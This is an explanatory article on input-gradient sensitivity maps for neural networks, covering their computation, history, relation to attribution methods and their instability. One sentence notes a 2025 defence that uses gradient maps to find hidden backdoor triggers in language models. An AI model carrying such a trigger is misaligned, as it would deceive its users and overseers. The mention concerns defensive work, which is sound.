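# Sensitivity maps as explanations: input-gradient saliency, its stability, and its use as a global measure of fidelity

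## How a sensitivity map is computed from a network's gradient

A sensitivity map shows how strongly a trained model's output would respond to a small change in each part of its input. For an image classifier, the map is an image the same size as the photograph, bright where a slight change to a pixel would change the output a lot and dark where it would hardly matter. Researchers use these maps mostly to explain single predictions. The map's values are derivatives of the output, so researchers can compute a map for any model with a differentiable output, and the method has spread well beyond photographs. For example, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, apply it to a neural network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that weather scientists use as the standard example of chaos.

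The names for these maps overlap, and the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives seven names for the wider family of methods. Here, "sensitivity map" and "saliency map" both mean the gradient map, while an "attribution map" is any assignment of importance to input features, by gradients or another method.

Vision scientists also use "saliency map" to mean a map of where people look in a picture, made from eye-tracking records or from a model that predicts them. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) makes the two meanings easy to confuse by describing a high-gradient pixel as one the network is "looking at". But a classifier takes in every pixel at once and has no gaze. The two kinds of map could disagree completely on the same photograph without either being wrong, since one concerns where people look and the other the network's gradient.

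### Scores, probabilities and the gradient

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one score (also called a logit) per class. For a greyscale photograph, the features are the brightness values of the pixels. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" become probabilities of 88% and 12%.

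The partial derivative of a score with respect to one feature is the rate at which the score changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. The input gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with the simplest case, a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The gradient is then the list of weights, which is the same for every image, and a large weight marks a pixel that matters for the class. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but near any given image a weighted sum approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that approximation are the gradient at that image. The gradient, and therefore the map, generally differs from image to image.

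Backpropagation computes the gradient. A network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. A forward pass runs the input through the chain and stores the value at every unit. A backward pass then works from the output towards the input, multiplying by each layer's derivative according to the chain rule. In training, the backward pass starts from the loss, a measure of error on labelled examples, and computes derivatives with respect to the weights. For a sensitivity map, the weights stay fixed, and the pass starts from a class score and continues back to the input. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all input features. Changing each feature slightly in turn and measuring the change in the score would give nearly the same values, but it would require a separate forward pass for each of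 the 120,000 features in a 200 by 200 pixel colour image.

A widespread choice for the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is one when the unit is on and zero when it is off, so on the way back an active unit passes the gradient through unchanged and an inactive unit blocks it. *Saliency Maps* has a small example: four units hold the values 1, 0, −1 and −10 before the ReLU, the gradients 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 arrive from above, and only the 0.4 gets through. (At exactly zero the function has a kink and no single slope. The rule of Simonyan and colleagues counts that case as off.)

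This on-off behaviour makes a ReLU network piecewise linear. In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) write the state of each layer as a mask of ones and zeros and point out that the masks are the only source of nonlinearity. With the masks fixed, each layer, and so the whole network, computes weighted sums plus constants. The input space is therefore divided into flat-sided regions, one for each pattern of active units that some input produces, and the gradient is constant within each region. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) uses the number of possible patterns to show that a network with N hidden units has at most 2 to the power N regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) report that a small trained classifier, five layers deep and 64 units wide, split a two-dimensional input space into 9,232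 regions. Another, trained to recognise pictures of clothing, had 78,178 in a single flat slice through its input space. Two similar images can easily lie in different regions, which may help explain why maps are often noisy.

### From the gradient to a picture

Making a map starts with choosing an output of the network. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the usual choice, the score of a target class before the softmax. The target is often the class that the model predicts, as in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), but it can be any class. For a picture that the network labels "cat", the gradient of the "dog" score is also a valid map, and it is sometimes more useful than the map for "cat".

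A class's probability is also differentiable, but it depends on the scores of all the classes. Simonyan and colleagues encountered this problem with a companion technique that generates an image to maximise a class, because the image can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the others. They tried maximising probabilities anyway and got less distinct images. A regression model has no classes, so Higgs and colleagues differentiate each forecast variable separately.

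The forward and backward passes produce one signed number per feature. A positive number means that raising the feature raises the score. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value, which ranks pixels by the strength of their influence in either direction. *Saliency Maps* also mentions showing the positive and negative parts separately. Squaring removes the sign too, but it makes a derivative three times as large as another nine times as large. On a single grey image, the choice between absolute and squared values affects only the contrast, because both keep the pixels in the same order, but the choice matters more when averaging over many inputs.

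Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, and hence three derivatives that must be combined into one number. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three absolute values, while *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) adds them up. These two rules can rank pixels differently, so two papers can publish different maps under the same name. Suppose the absolute derivatives are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at one pixel and 0.4 in every channel of another. The first pixel ranks higher by the maximum (0.5 against 0.4), but the second ranks higher by the sum (1.2 against 0.8).

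The last step is to arrange the numbers in the rows and columns of the image and show large values as bright. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, because their network classified images in that way.

For text, one takes the gradient of the score with respect to each token's embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word or word fragment inside the model). The gradient's length, or L2 norm, gives a single number for each token. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses this method in a defence against hidden triggers in language models.

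### A map worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU units and one score S:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3)
- S = 3h₁ + 4h₂

At the input (1, 1), the first unit receives 2 − 1 = 1, so it is on. The second unit receives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so it is off. The score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3.

The backward pass starts with the derivative of the score, which is 3 with respect to h₁ and 4 with respect to h₂. The first unit passes its derivative back unchanged, and the second sets its derivative to 0. The first unit's input weights are 2 and −1, so the gradient is 3 × (2, −1) = (6, −3), and the map in absolute values is (6, 3). At this input the score is twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. We can check the gradient for x₁ directly by raising x₁ to 1.1, which gives h₁ = 1.2 and S = 3.6, a rise of 0.6 for a change of 0.1.

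Two units allow at most four on-off patterns, and this network has all four.

| Active units | Score inside the cell | Example input | Gradient | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | 6x₁ − 3x₂ | (1, 1) | (6, −3) | (6, 3) |
| h₁ and h₂ | 10x₁ + x₂ − 12 | (2, 2) | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| h₂ only | 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 12 | (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| neither | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The weights are the same in every row, so the map changes only because the pattern of active units changes. In one cell x₁ matters ten times as much as x₂, in another they matter equally, and in the last the map is blank.

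Differentiating the probability instead of the score would have given a different gradient. Suppose a second class has a constant score of 0. At (1, 1), the first class then has a probability of 95.3%, and the gradient of that probability is about (0.27, −0.14), which has the same direction as the score's gradient but is less than a twentieth of the size. At (2, 2), the score is 10 and the probability is 99.995%. The derivative of the score with respect to x₁ has risen from 6 to 10, but the derivative of the probability has fallen below 0.0005, because the softmax is almost flat when one class's score is much higher than the other's.

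### From one map per dataset to one map per image

Differentiating a network's output with respect to its input predates image sensitivity maps and began as a way to choose which inputs to remove. Steppe's 1994 dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviews several measures for deciding which input features a network could do without. One of them, introduced by Dennis Ruck in 1990, was already called saliency. It sums the absolute derivatives of all the outputs with respect to a feature, over every training example and over a range of artificial values that replace each feature in turn.

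In a paper with Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete, appended to *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Zurada (1994) put the derivative in matrix form. Their formula generalizes the hand calculation above. It multiplies the output weights, the slopes of the hidden units and the input weights, with smooth slopes in place of the ReLU's one and zero and an extra factor for the slope of the output units. They noted that every training example produces a different matrix, because the slopes depend on the values inside the network. Each matrix was something like a map for one example, but they wanted a single assessment of each input, so they combined the matrices over the training set.

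In the first test, the network had four inputs, and the fourth was irrelevant to both outputs. Its sensitivity was low, and a network without it trained to the same accuracy. Removing a useful input instead left the error near 0.25 per example, against a target of 0.001. But in the second test, which had 20 inputs and noisy data, two inputs with a small influence on the outputs ranked lower in sensitivity than some that had none.

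Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) drew saliency maps as pictures in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*. They defined the saliency of an input as the rise in training error when one removes that input and retrains the network, not as the derivative of an output. Their data were two sets of 64 PET scans (positron emission tomography, an indirect three-dimensional measurement of brain activity), each with eight scans from each of eight subjects. In one set, the subjects moved their eyes at different rates, and a network learned to predict the rate. In the other, they either rested or did a finger exercise, and a network learned to tell which.

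Each scan had 34,863 active voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, so retraining a network once for each voxel was impractical. Mørch and colleagues instead approximated the rise in error with a Taylor expansion, which needs only derivatives of the error, and ignored the effect of retraining. The first-order term alone gave a map almost identical to the one they computed directly, also without retraining. The comparison therefore supports the expansion but doesn't show that retraining was safe to ignore. The maps were sensible. The visual cortex stood out for the eye movements, in agreement with other analyses of the same scans, and the primary sensory-motor cortex stood out for the finger exercise.

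All these measures describe a network over a whole dataset. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues objected that neural-network research had taken only this "ensemble view", which does not explain individual cases. They proposed computing the gradient of the class probability, rather than of the score, for each prediction.

Their best evidence comes from a classifier trained on 2,000 compounds to predict mutagenicity, the capacity to cause mutations in DNA, from counts of 142 molecular substructures. On 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful had mostly positive gradients, meaning that more of the substructure would raise the predicted risk. The gradient for one substructure, the epoxide group, was just below zero for nearly all steroids containing it but positive for nearly all other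 compounds containing it, a difference that a single figure for the whole test set would have hidden. Chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to this group's mutagenic effect.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the per-input gradient to large image networks four years later. Their network had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs, and a single backward pass produced a map for any picture. To test whether the maps located objects, they treated the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background. A colour-segmentation algorithm then filled in the rest, because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object rather than the whole object. They entered the resulting boxes in a 2013 competition and, with five guesses per image, missed the object in 46.4% of images. The winner missed it in 29.9%,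 but had trained on object locations, while their network had seen only class labels.

Global sensitivity measures came before the per-image map that is now standard. They become relevant again when comparing two models, such as a surrogate and the model it imitates. A surrogate is usually used because it is simpler, smaller or open to inspection, and its prediction fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the original. Baehrens and colleagues needed a surrogate for a support vector machine that classified handwritten digits as twos or eights, because it gave no probability to differentiate. They fitted a smooth model to its predictions and took the gradients of that model. The two models disagreed on 2% of the test digits, so prediction fidelity was high, but this agreement does not show whether both models relied on the same pixels.

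## What the gradient measures and what it leaves out

Whether two models rely on the same pixels depends on what "rely" means, and the gradient gives the word a narrow meaning. A map is a first-order prediction of how the chosen output f responds when the d features of an input x change by a list of very small amounts δ:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ₁ × ∂f/∂x₁ + … + δ_d × ∂f/∂x_d

As the change shrinks, the error of the prediction shrinks faster, but for larger changes there is no guarantee.

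The two-unit network from the previous section has a score of 3 and a gradient of (6, −3) at the input (1, 1). For small changes to the input, the formula predicts the change in score exactly, because the same unit stays active. If we raise both inputs by 1, the formula predicts a rise of 6 − 3 = 3, but the score rises by 7, from 3 to 10. The second unit switches on halfway, at (1.5, 1.5), and the gradient at (1, 1) contains no information about it.

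### Sensitivity and contribution

Someone who asks for an explanation usually wants to know each feature's contribution, which is how much of the output comes from the feature's presence. This can differ completely from the output's sensitivity to the feature. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, gives the example of sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at (0, 0), where the output is 1. The derivative is cos(0) = 1 with respect to x₁ and −sin(0) = 0 with respect to x₂, so a sensitivity map shows only x₁. But the first term adds sin(0) = 0 to the output and the second adds cos(0) = 1, so all of the output comes from x₂. The two quantities also have different units. For a model that predicts rainfall from temperature, a sensitivity is in millimetres per degree and a contribution is in millimetres.

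*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses the example of a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a rooster. The sensitivity map shows which pixels to change to make the picture look more or less like a rooster to the network, not what made it look like one. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the same point about maps of squared derivatives. The squared derivatives sum to the squared length of the gradient, so they break down the function's local variation rather than its value.

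*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) includes a regression example in which three of the four features had linear effects. The gradient method gave each of these three a relevance of about one for every input. These values are correct as slopes, but a feature with a slope of one adds 5 to the prediction when its value is 5 and nothing when its value is 0, and the gradient is the same in both cases. The paper concludes that plain gradients are unsuitable for attributing individual effects.

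The literature still confuses sensitivity with contribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes input gradients as a way "to quantify each feature's contribution to the model's output".

The confusion may arise partly because contribution has no agreed definition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a method must find d importance values from a single prediction, which leaves infinitely many solutions. Even the sine and cosine example involves an assumption, since x₂ is 0 there and someone who regards 0 as the absence of x₂ could argue that it contributed nothing. Sensitivity needs no such assumption, but it's often not what people want to know.

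Neither quantity is a causal effect in the world. Sarpong and Commey explain that inferring a causal effect from an attribution requires assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. If a model predicts illness from a list of prescriptions, the gradient for one drug describes how editing the list changes the prediction, not how taking the drug affects a patient.

### Saturation and two ways around it

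Sensitivity and contribution come apart most clearly where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input and one ReLU unit:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the unit receives 1 − 2 = −1, so it is off and the gradient is 0. The map is therefore blank, even though x is the only feature and setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The blank map is correct about small changes, since moving x from 2 to 1.9 does not change the output.

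Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a failure. If an input and a baseline (a reference input that represents the absence of features) differ in one feature and give different outputs, they require that feature to receive a nonzero attribution. They call this requirement "sensitivity", although sensitivity maps fail it.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a two-input example of saturation, which we can write as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) both derivatives are 0. Saturation is also a problem for methods that delete features one at a time, because the output stays at 1 when either input alone drops to 0, and falls to 0 only when both do. A network that can recognise a dog from either ear alone might behave this way.

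A common alternative multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a weighted sum, this gradient times input is exactly the term each feature adds. For other functions, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains, it is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. The estimate uses the slope at the input all the way to zero, so it can be badly wrong. In the saturation example it gives 2 × 0 = 0. Shrikumar and colleagues also describe a unit that computes max(0, x − 10). Just above the threshold, at x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 but gradient times input is 10.1.

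The estimate is exact for a ReLU network with no added constants, because the score within each region is then just a weighted sum of the inputs. Most networks do have added constants, but in a ReLU network without them, two more elaborate methods also reduce to gradient times input, as *Towards Unified Attribution* notes, citing *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). One is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules. The other is a form of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, which replaces slopes with differences from a reference input.

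Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), dα

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations along the line approximate the integral.

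The two-unit network gives three different answers at (2, 2), where its score is 10. Its score at the baseline, (0, 0), is 0.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 1 | no meaning |
| Gradient times input | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Integrated gradients | 14 | −4 | 10 |

The gradient-times-input values sum to more than twice the score. Integrated gradients sum to the correct total and give x₂ a negative value, because its derivative is −3 for the first three-quarters of the path and 1 for the last quarter. Since the derivative is 1 at the input, a small increase in x₂ would raise the score, even though x₂ lowered it overall along the path from the baseline.

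Integrated gradients divide the change in output from a baseline to the input among the input's features, so the attributions depend on the baseline. In the saturation example, a baseline of 1 would give an attribution of 0 because the output is the same at the baseline and at the input. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. Every black pixel in the input then receives an attribution of zero, however much the network depends on that pixel being black.

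Methods that satisfy completeness can still disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3, and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first feature. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages each feature's effect over every order of switching the features on, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues, discussing an earlier DeepLIFT rule that also gives everything to one feature, object that this hides the relevance of the other. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which attribution is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

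### Scores or log-probabilities

A sensitivity map needs no baseline, but it depends on the choice of output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the usual choice, the score, has a serious weakness. Adding any function g(x) to the score of every class changes every score's gradient by the gradient of g, but leaves all the probabilities the same at every input. This is because the addition multiplies every term in the softmax by e^g(x), which cancels in the division.

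For example, suppose the two-unit network has a second class whose score is always 0. Adding 20x₂ to both scores raises them at (1, 1) from 3 and 0 to 23 and 20, and the first class's probability stays at 95.3%. But the gradient of the first score changes from (6, −3) to (6, 17), so x₂ appears almost three times as important as x₁ instead of half as important. The original and modified networks make identical predictions everywhere, so they have the same loss on every training example, and the loss can't be used to choose between them.

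The logarithm of the probability avoids the problem. Its gradient is the gradient of the class's own score minus the average of all the scores' gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities:

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

The probabilities add up to one, so the extra ∇g appears once in each term and cancels. In the example, the gradient of the log-probability is about (0.28, −0.14) both before and after the shift. The shift also doesn't change the gradient of the probability itself, which Baehrens and colleagues used, or the gradient of the difference between two scores.

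The gradient of a log-probability is close to zero when the prediction is very confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can then dominate it. They also show that a small, fast ripple in the loss can change its gradient a great deal. For example, adding a sine wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change each derivative by up to 10. The models with and without the ripple do differ in this case, but their predictions would be almost the same.

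If a score's gradient can be almost anything, it is puzzling that real maps often show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret treat e^f, where f is the class score, as an unnormalised probability density over images, so the score's gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class. They suggest that maps look sensible when this implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

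To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had standard training. The second used score-matching, which pushes the gradients towards those of the data's true log-density, and the third used a penalty designed to do the opposite. The fourth used a penalty on the length of the gradient. They then generated images by following each network's gradient uphill from random inputs and counted how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

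| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The quality of the maps followed the same pattern. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average colour, the networks with score-matching or the gradient-length penalty kept their accuracy best, and the network with anti-score-matching did worst. This could partly be because the better networks are less easily disturbed by altered pixels, so the researchers also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace in the standard network's input. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks worked better than the standard network's own.

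This supports the hypothesis, but it's a problem for using a map to explain a particular model. If another network's map does better than the model's own, the test probably measures how well a map finds the object in the picture, whichever model it comes from. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of a better density from that of smoother gradients, since the simple penalty on length, which involved no density training, did best at generating images.

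Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients for interpretation or, failing that, recommend using them only with score-matched or gradient-penalised models. They show that misleading score gradients are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them, so this advice seems stronger than their argument supports. Log-probability gradients are clearly safer for comparing two models, however, because models with identical probabilities at every input have identical log-probability gradients, while their score gradients can differ by any amount.

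### Units and directions in which the data never vary

A derivative also depends on the units of the feature. If a model predicts house prices from the distance to a station, switching from metres to kilometres multiplies the derivative by 1,000 without changing any prediction. A map that ranks distance against floor area therefore depends partly on the choice of units. The problem hardly arises for greyscale images, where all pixels share one unit, but it is unavoidable in tables of mixed measurements. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the derivatives comparable, but they then depend on the dataset.

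Rescaling a feature doesn't change gradient times input, because the feature's value shrinks by the same factor as the derivative grows. Moving the feature's zero point does change it. Suppose a score rises by 0.5 per degree and the temperature is 20 °C. Gradient times input is then 10 in Celsius but about 147 in kelvin (293.15 K). Integrated gradients from a baseline of 10 °C give 5 on both scales, as long as the baseline is converted too. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls this property affine scale invariance.

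The data can also leave the gradient undetermined. If two features are equal in every example, the functions 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 101x₁ − 99x₂ give the same output on all the data, but their gradients are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (101, −99). The examples determine only the sum of the two derivatives, because the difference between the derivatives affects the output only when the features differ.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out what training does in such directions. They studied a network with one hidden layer, trained only that layer's weights, and assumed that all the data lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, and these have no component outside the subspace. The outside part of the weights therefore keeps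 its random starting value, and the gradient inherits it. If the input space has d dimensions, ℓ of which the data never use, and k of the m hidden units are active, the length of the outside part of the gradient is, with high probability, at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

This is about 0.35 when half the units are active and half the dimensions are unused, regardless of the network's size. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights can reduce it.

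Real images come close to meeting the assumption. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and 153 account for 95%. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%.

But "close" may not be enough for the starting values to survive training. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared gradients before and after training on four image datasets. The trained gradients were at least ten times as large as the initial ones and uncorrelated with them. Real images probably vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so training can change the gradient in those directions. If so, the random starting values are a poor explanation for noisy maps, although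 the gradient could still be poorly constrained in directions where images vary little.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) proposes that a gradient-based explanation is better the more closely it follows directions in which a small step stays near real data. In *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proved a related equivalence for very small random noise. The share of the gradient's squared length in directions that lead away from the data equals the share of the output's mean squared response caused by noise in those directions. So an odd-looking map can accurately describe a model that responds strongly to changes no real image would contain.

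### Whether the brightest pixels matter most

Shah and colleagues tested whether pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction, as most readers of a saliency map assume. They first trained a network and ranked the pixels of every image by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's score. They then made two copies of the dataset, one that kept only the top k% of pixels in each image and one that kept only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. They trained a new network on each copy. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the test accuracy of the network trained on the top-ranked pixels minus that of the network trained on the bottom-ranked pixels. A positive difference supports the assumption, and a random ranking gives zero on average.

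The results depended on the dataset and the network. For simple fully connected networks, the difference was positive on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) but no better than random for most values of k on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). For the deeper ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. For three other architectures on CIFAR-10, the difference at k = 20% was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points.

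The same architectures scored about 15 points after adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and stronger training gave higher scores.

DiffROAR assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original one, a weakness that Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the relevant pixels were. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. The digit appears in the top or bottom block at random. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks.

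Shah and colleagues explain this by feature leakage, meaning that a map highlights places where the relevant feature appears in other images as well as in this one. When they always put the digit at the top, the gradients of standard networks highlighted only the digit, as the explanation predicts. They also proved a version of it for a simplified dataset, in which one of several positions holds the signal and the rest are empty or contain noise. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin and whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal could occur and zero at the others. In an experiment with ten positions, five of which could hold the signal, a trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way while classifying every test example correctly.

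Leakage is much less surprising if the map is read as a measure of sensitivity. Drawing part of a digit over the uninformative block might well change the score, even if the block's current contents have no effect on the predicted class. Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a reader could easily conclude that the block's pattern of lines mattered to the prediction. Gradient times input would prevent leakage in the simplified dataset without noise, because every position except the one with the signal contains a zero. In BlockMNIST the pattern of lines is not blank, and the other methods that Shah and colleagues tried there also highlighted it, including integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. So a method designed to measure contribution doesn't necessarily avoid leakage.

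Adversarially trained networks again did better, and their gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues left open how the training achieves this. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju later proposed an explanation based on the directions in which real data vary. They proved that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies entirely in the parts of an image that carry information about the class, such as the bird rather than the background. Their experiments suggest that robust training brings ordinary networks closer to this ideal by making them less responsive to changes that lead away from the data. The ideal is only useful if the background is uninformative. In a dataset that mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, the background helps to identify the class, so an accurate map should highlight it too.

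## Why a map can change when the input barely changes

Two photographs that look the same and get almost the same prediction can have very different sensitivity maps. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for such a pair by slightly altering a picture of a bull mastiff. A ResNet gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, but the two maps were very different. "Instability" here means a large change in a map caused by an input change that barely affects the prediction.

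### Curvature and region borders

If a model is smooth, its second derivatives show how quickly the gradient changes. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of these second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the derivative with respect to feature i changes as feature j changes. For a small change δ in the input, the gradient of the score S changes by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

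The map is therefore unstable where the score curves sharply. A weighted sum has no curvature, so its map never changes.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use this formula to explain why inputs with many features are vulnerable. They take a model that passes a weighted sum through a smooth function g, so that S = g(w·x). A change δ then alters every derivative by the same relative amount:

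(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

Suppose δ changes every pixel value by ε, upwards where its weight in w is positive and downwards where it is negative. Then w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the d weights are equal in size and w has Euclidean norm 1, that sum is √d, or about 346 for a 200 by 200 colour image. The relative change in the gradient can therefore be large even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

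This model is too simple to show real instability. All the derivatives grow or shrink together, so the pixels keep their ranking and only the overall brightness of the map changes. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its sum, which would cancel this effect. The map's pattern can change only if the model has at least two units with different weights. In the simple model, the direction that changes the gradient most is also the direction that changes the score most. In deeper networks, these directions can be at right angles, as Ghorbani and colleagues found when they compared them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the map can change a lot while the score hardly changes.

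In a ReLU network the Hessian gives no warning. It is zero inside each linear region, where the gradient is constant, and the whole change happens as a jump at the border between two regions. The two-unit network from the first section has such a border where x₁ + x₂ = 3, because its second unit switches on there. Here are two inputs on either side:

| Input | Active units | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
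| (1.490, 1.480) | h₁ only | 4.5 | (6, −3) |
| (1.499, 1.510) | h₁ and h₂ | 4.5 | (10, 1) |

Neither feature changes by more than 0.03, and the scores are identical, but the derivative for x₂ has changed sign.

### Close outputs do not imply close gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret's point about small, fast ripples is even starker in a function of one variable:

f(x) = x + e·sin(x/e²), with e = 0.01

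The sine term has a height of 0.01, so f(x) never differs from x by more than 0.01. The derivative is

f′(x) = 1 + (1/e)·cos(x/e²) = 1 + 100·cos(10,000x)

which ranges from −99 to 101, while the derivative of x is 1 everywhere. When x moves from 0 to π/10,000, or about 0.0003, the output also rises by about 0.0003, but the derivative falls from 101 to −99.

A smaller e makes the outputs closer and the gradients further apart. With e = 0.001, f(x) stays within 0.001 of x, but its derivative ranges from −999 to 1,001. So unless two models' outputs are exactly equal, their gradients can differ greatly however close the outputs are. A surrogate could match the original model's predictions to three decimal places and still have completely different sensitivity maps.

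If two functions have similar gradients, their outputs are also similar, apart from a constant. For example, if the derivatives of two functions of one variable never differ by more than 0.01, then over a step of length 1 the changes in their outputs can't differ by more than 0.01 either. Agreement in gradients is therefore a stricter requirement than agreement in outputs. Trained networks may not contain ripples as extreme as those in the earlier example.

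### Shattered gradients in deep networks

Depth makes gradients more irregular, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied ReLU networks with random weights. For the simplest networks, which mapped one number to another and had 200 units in each hidden layer, they computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

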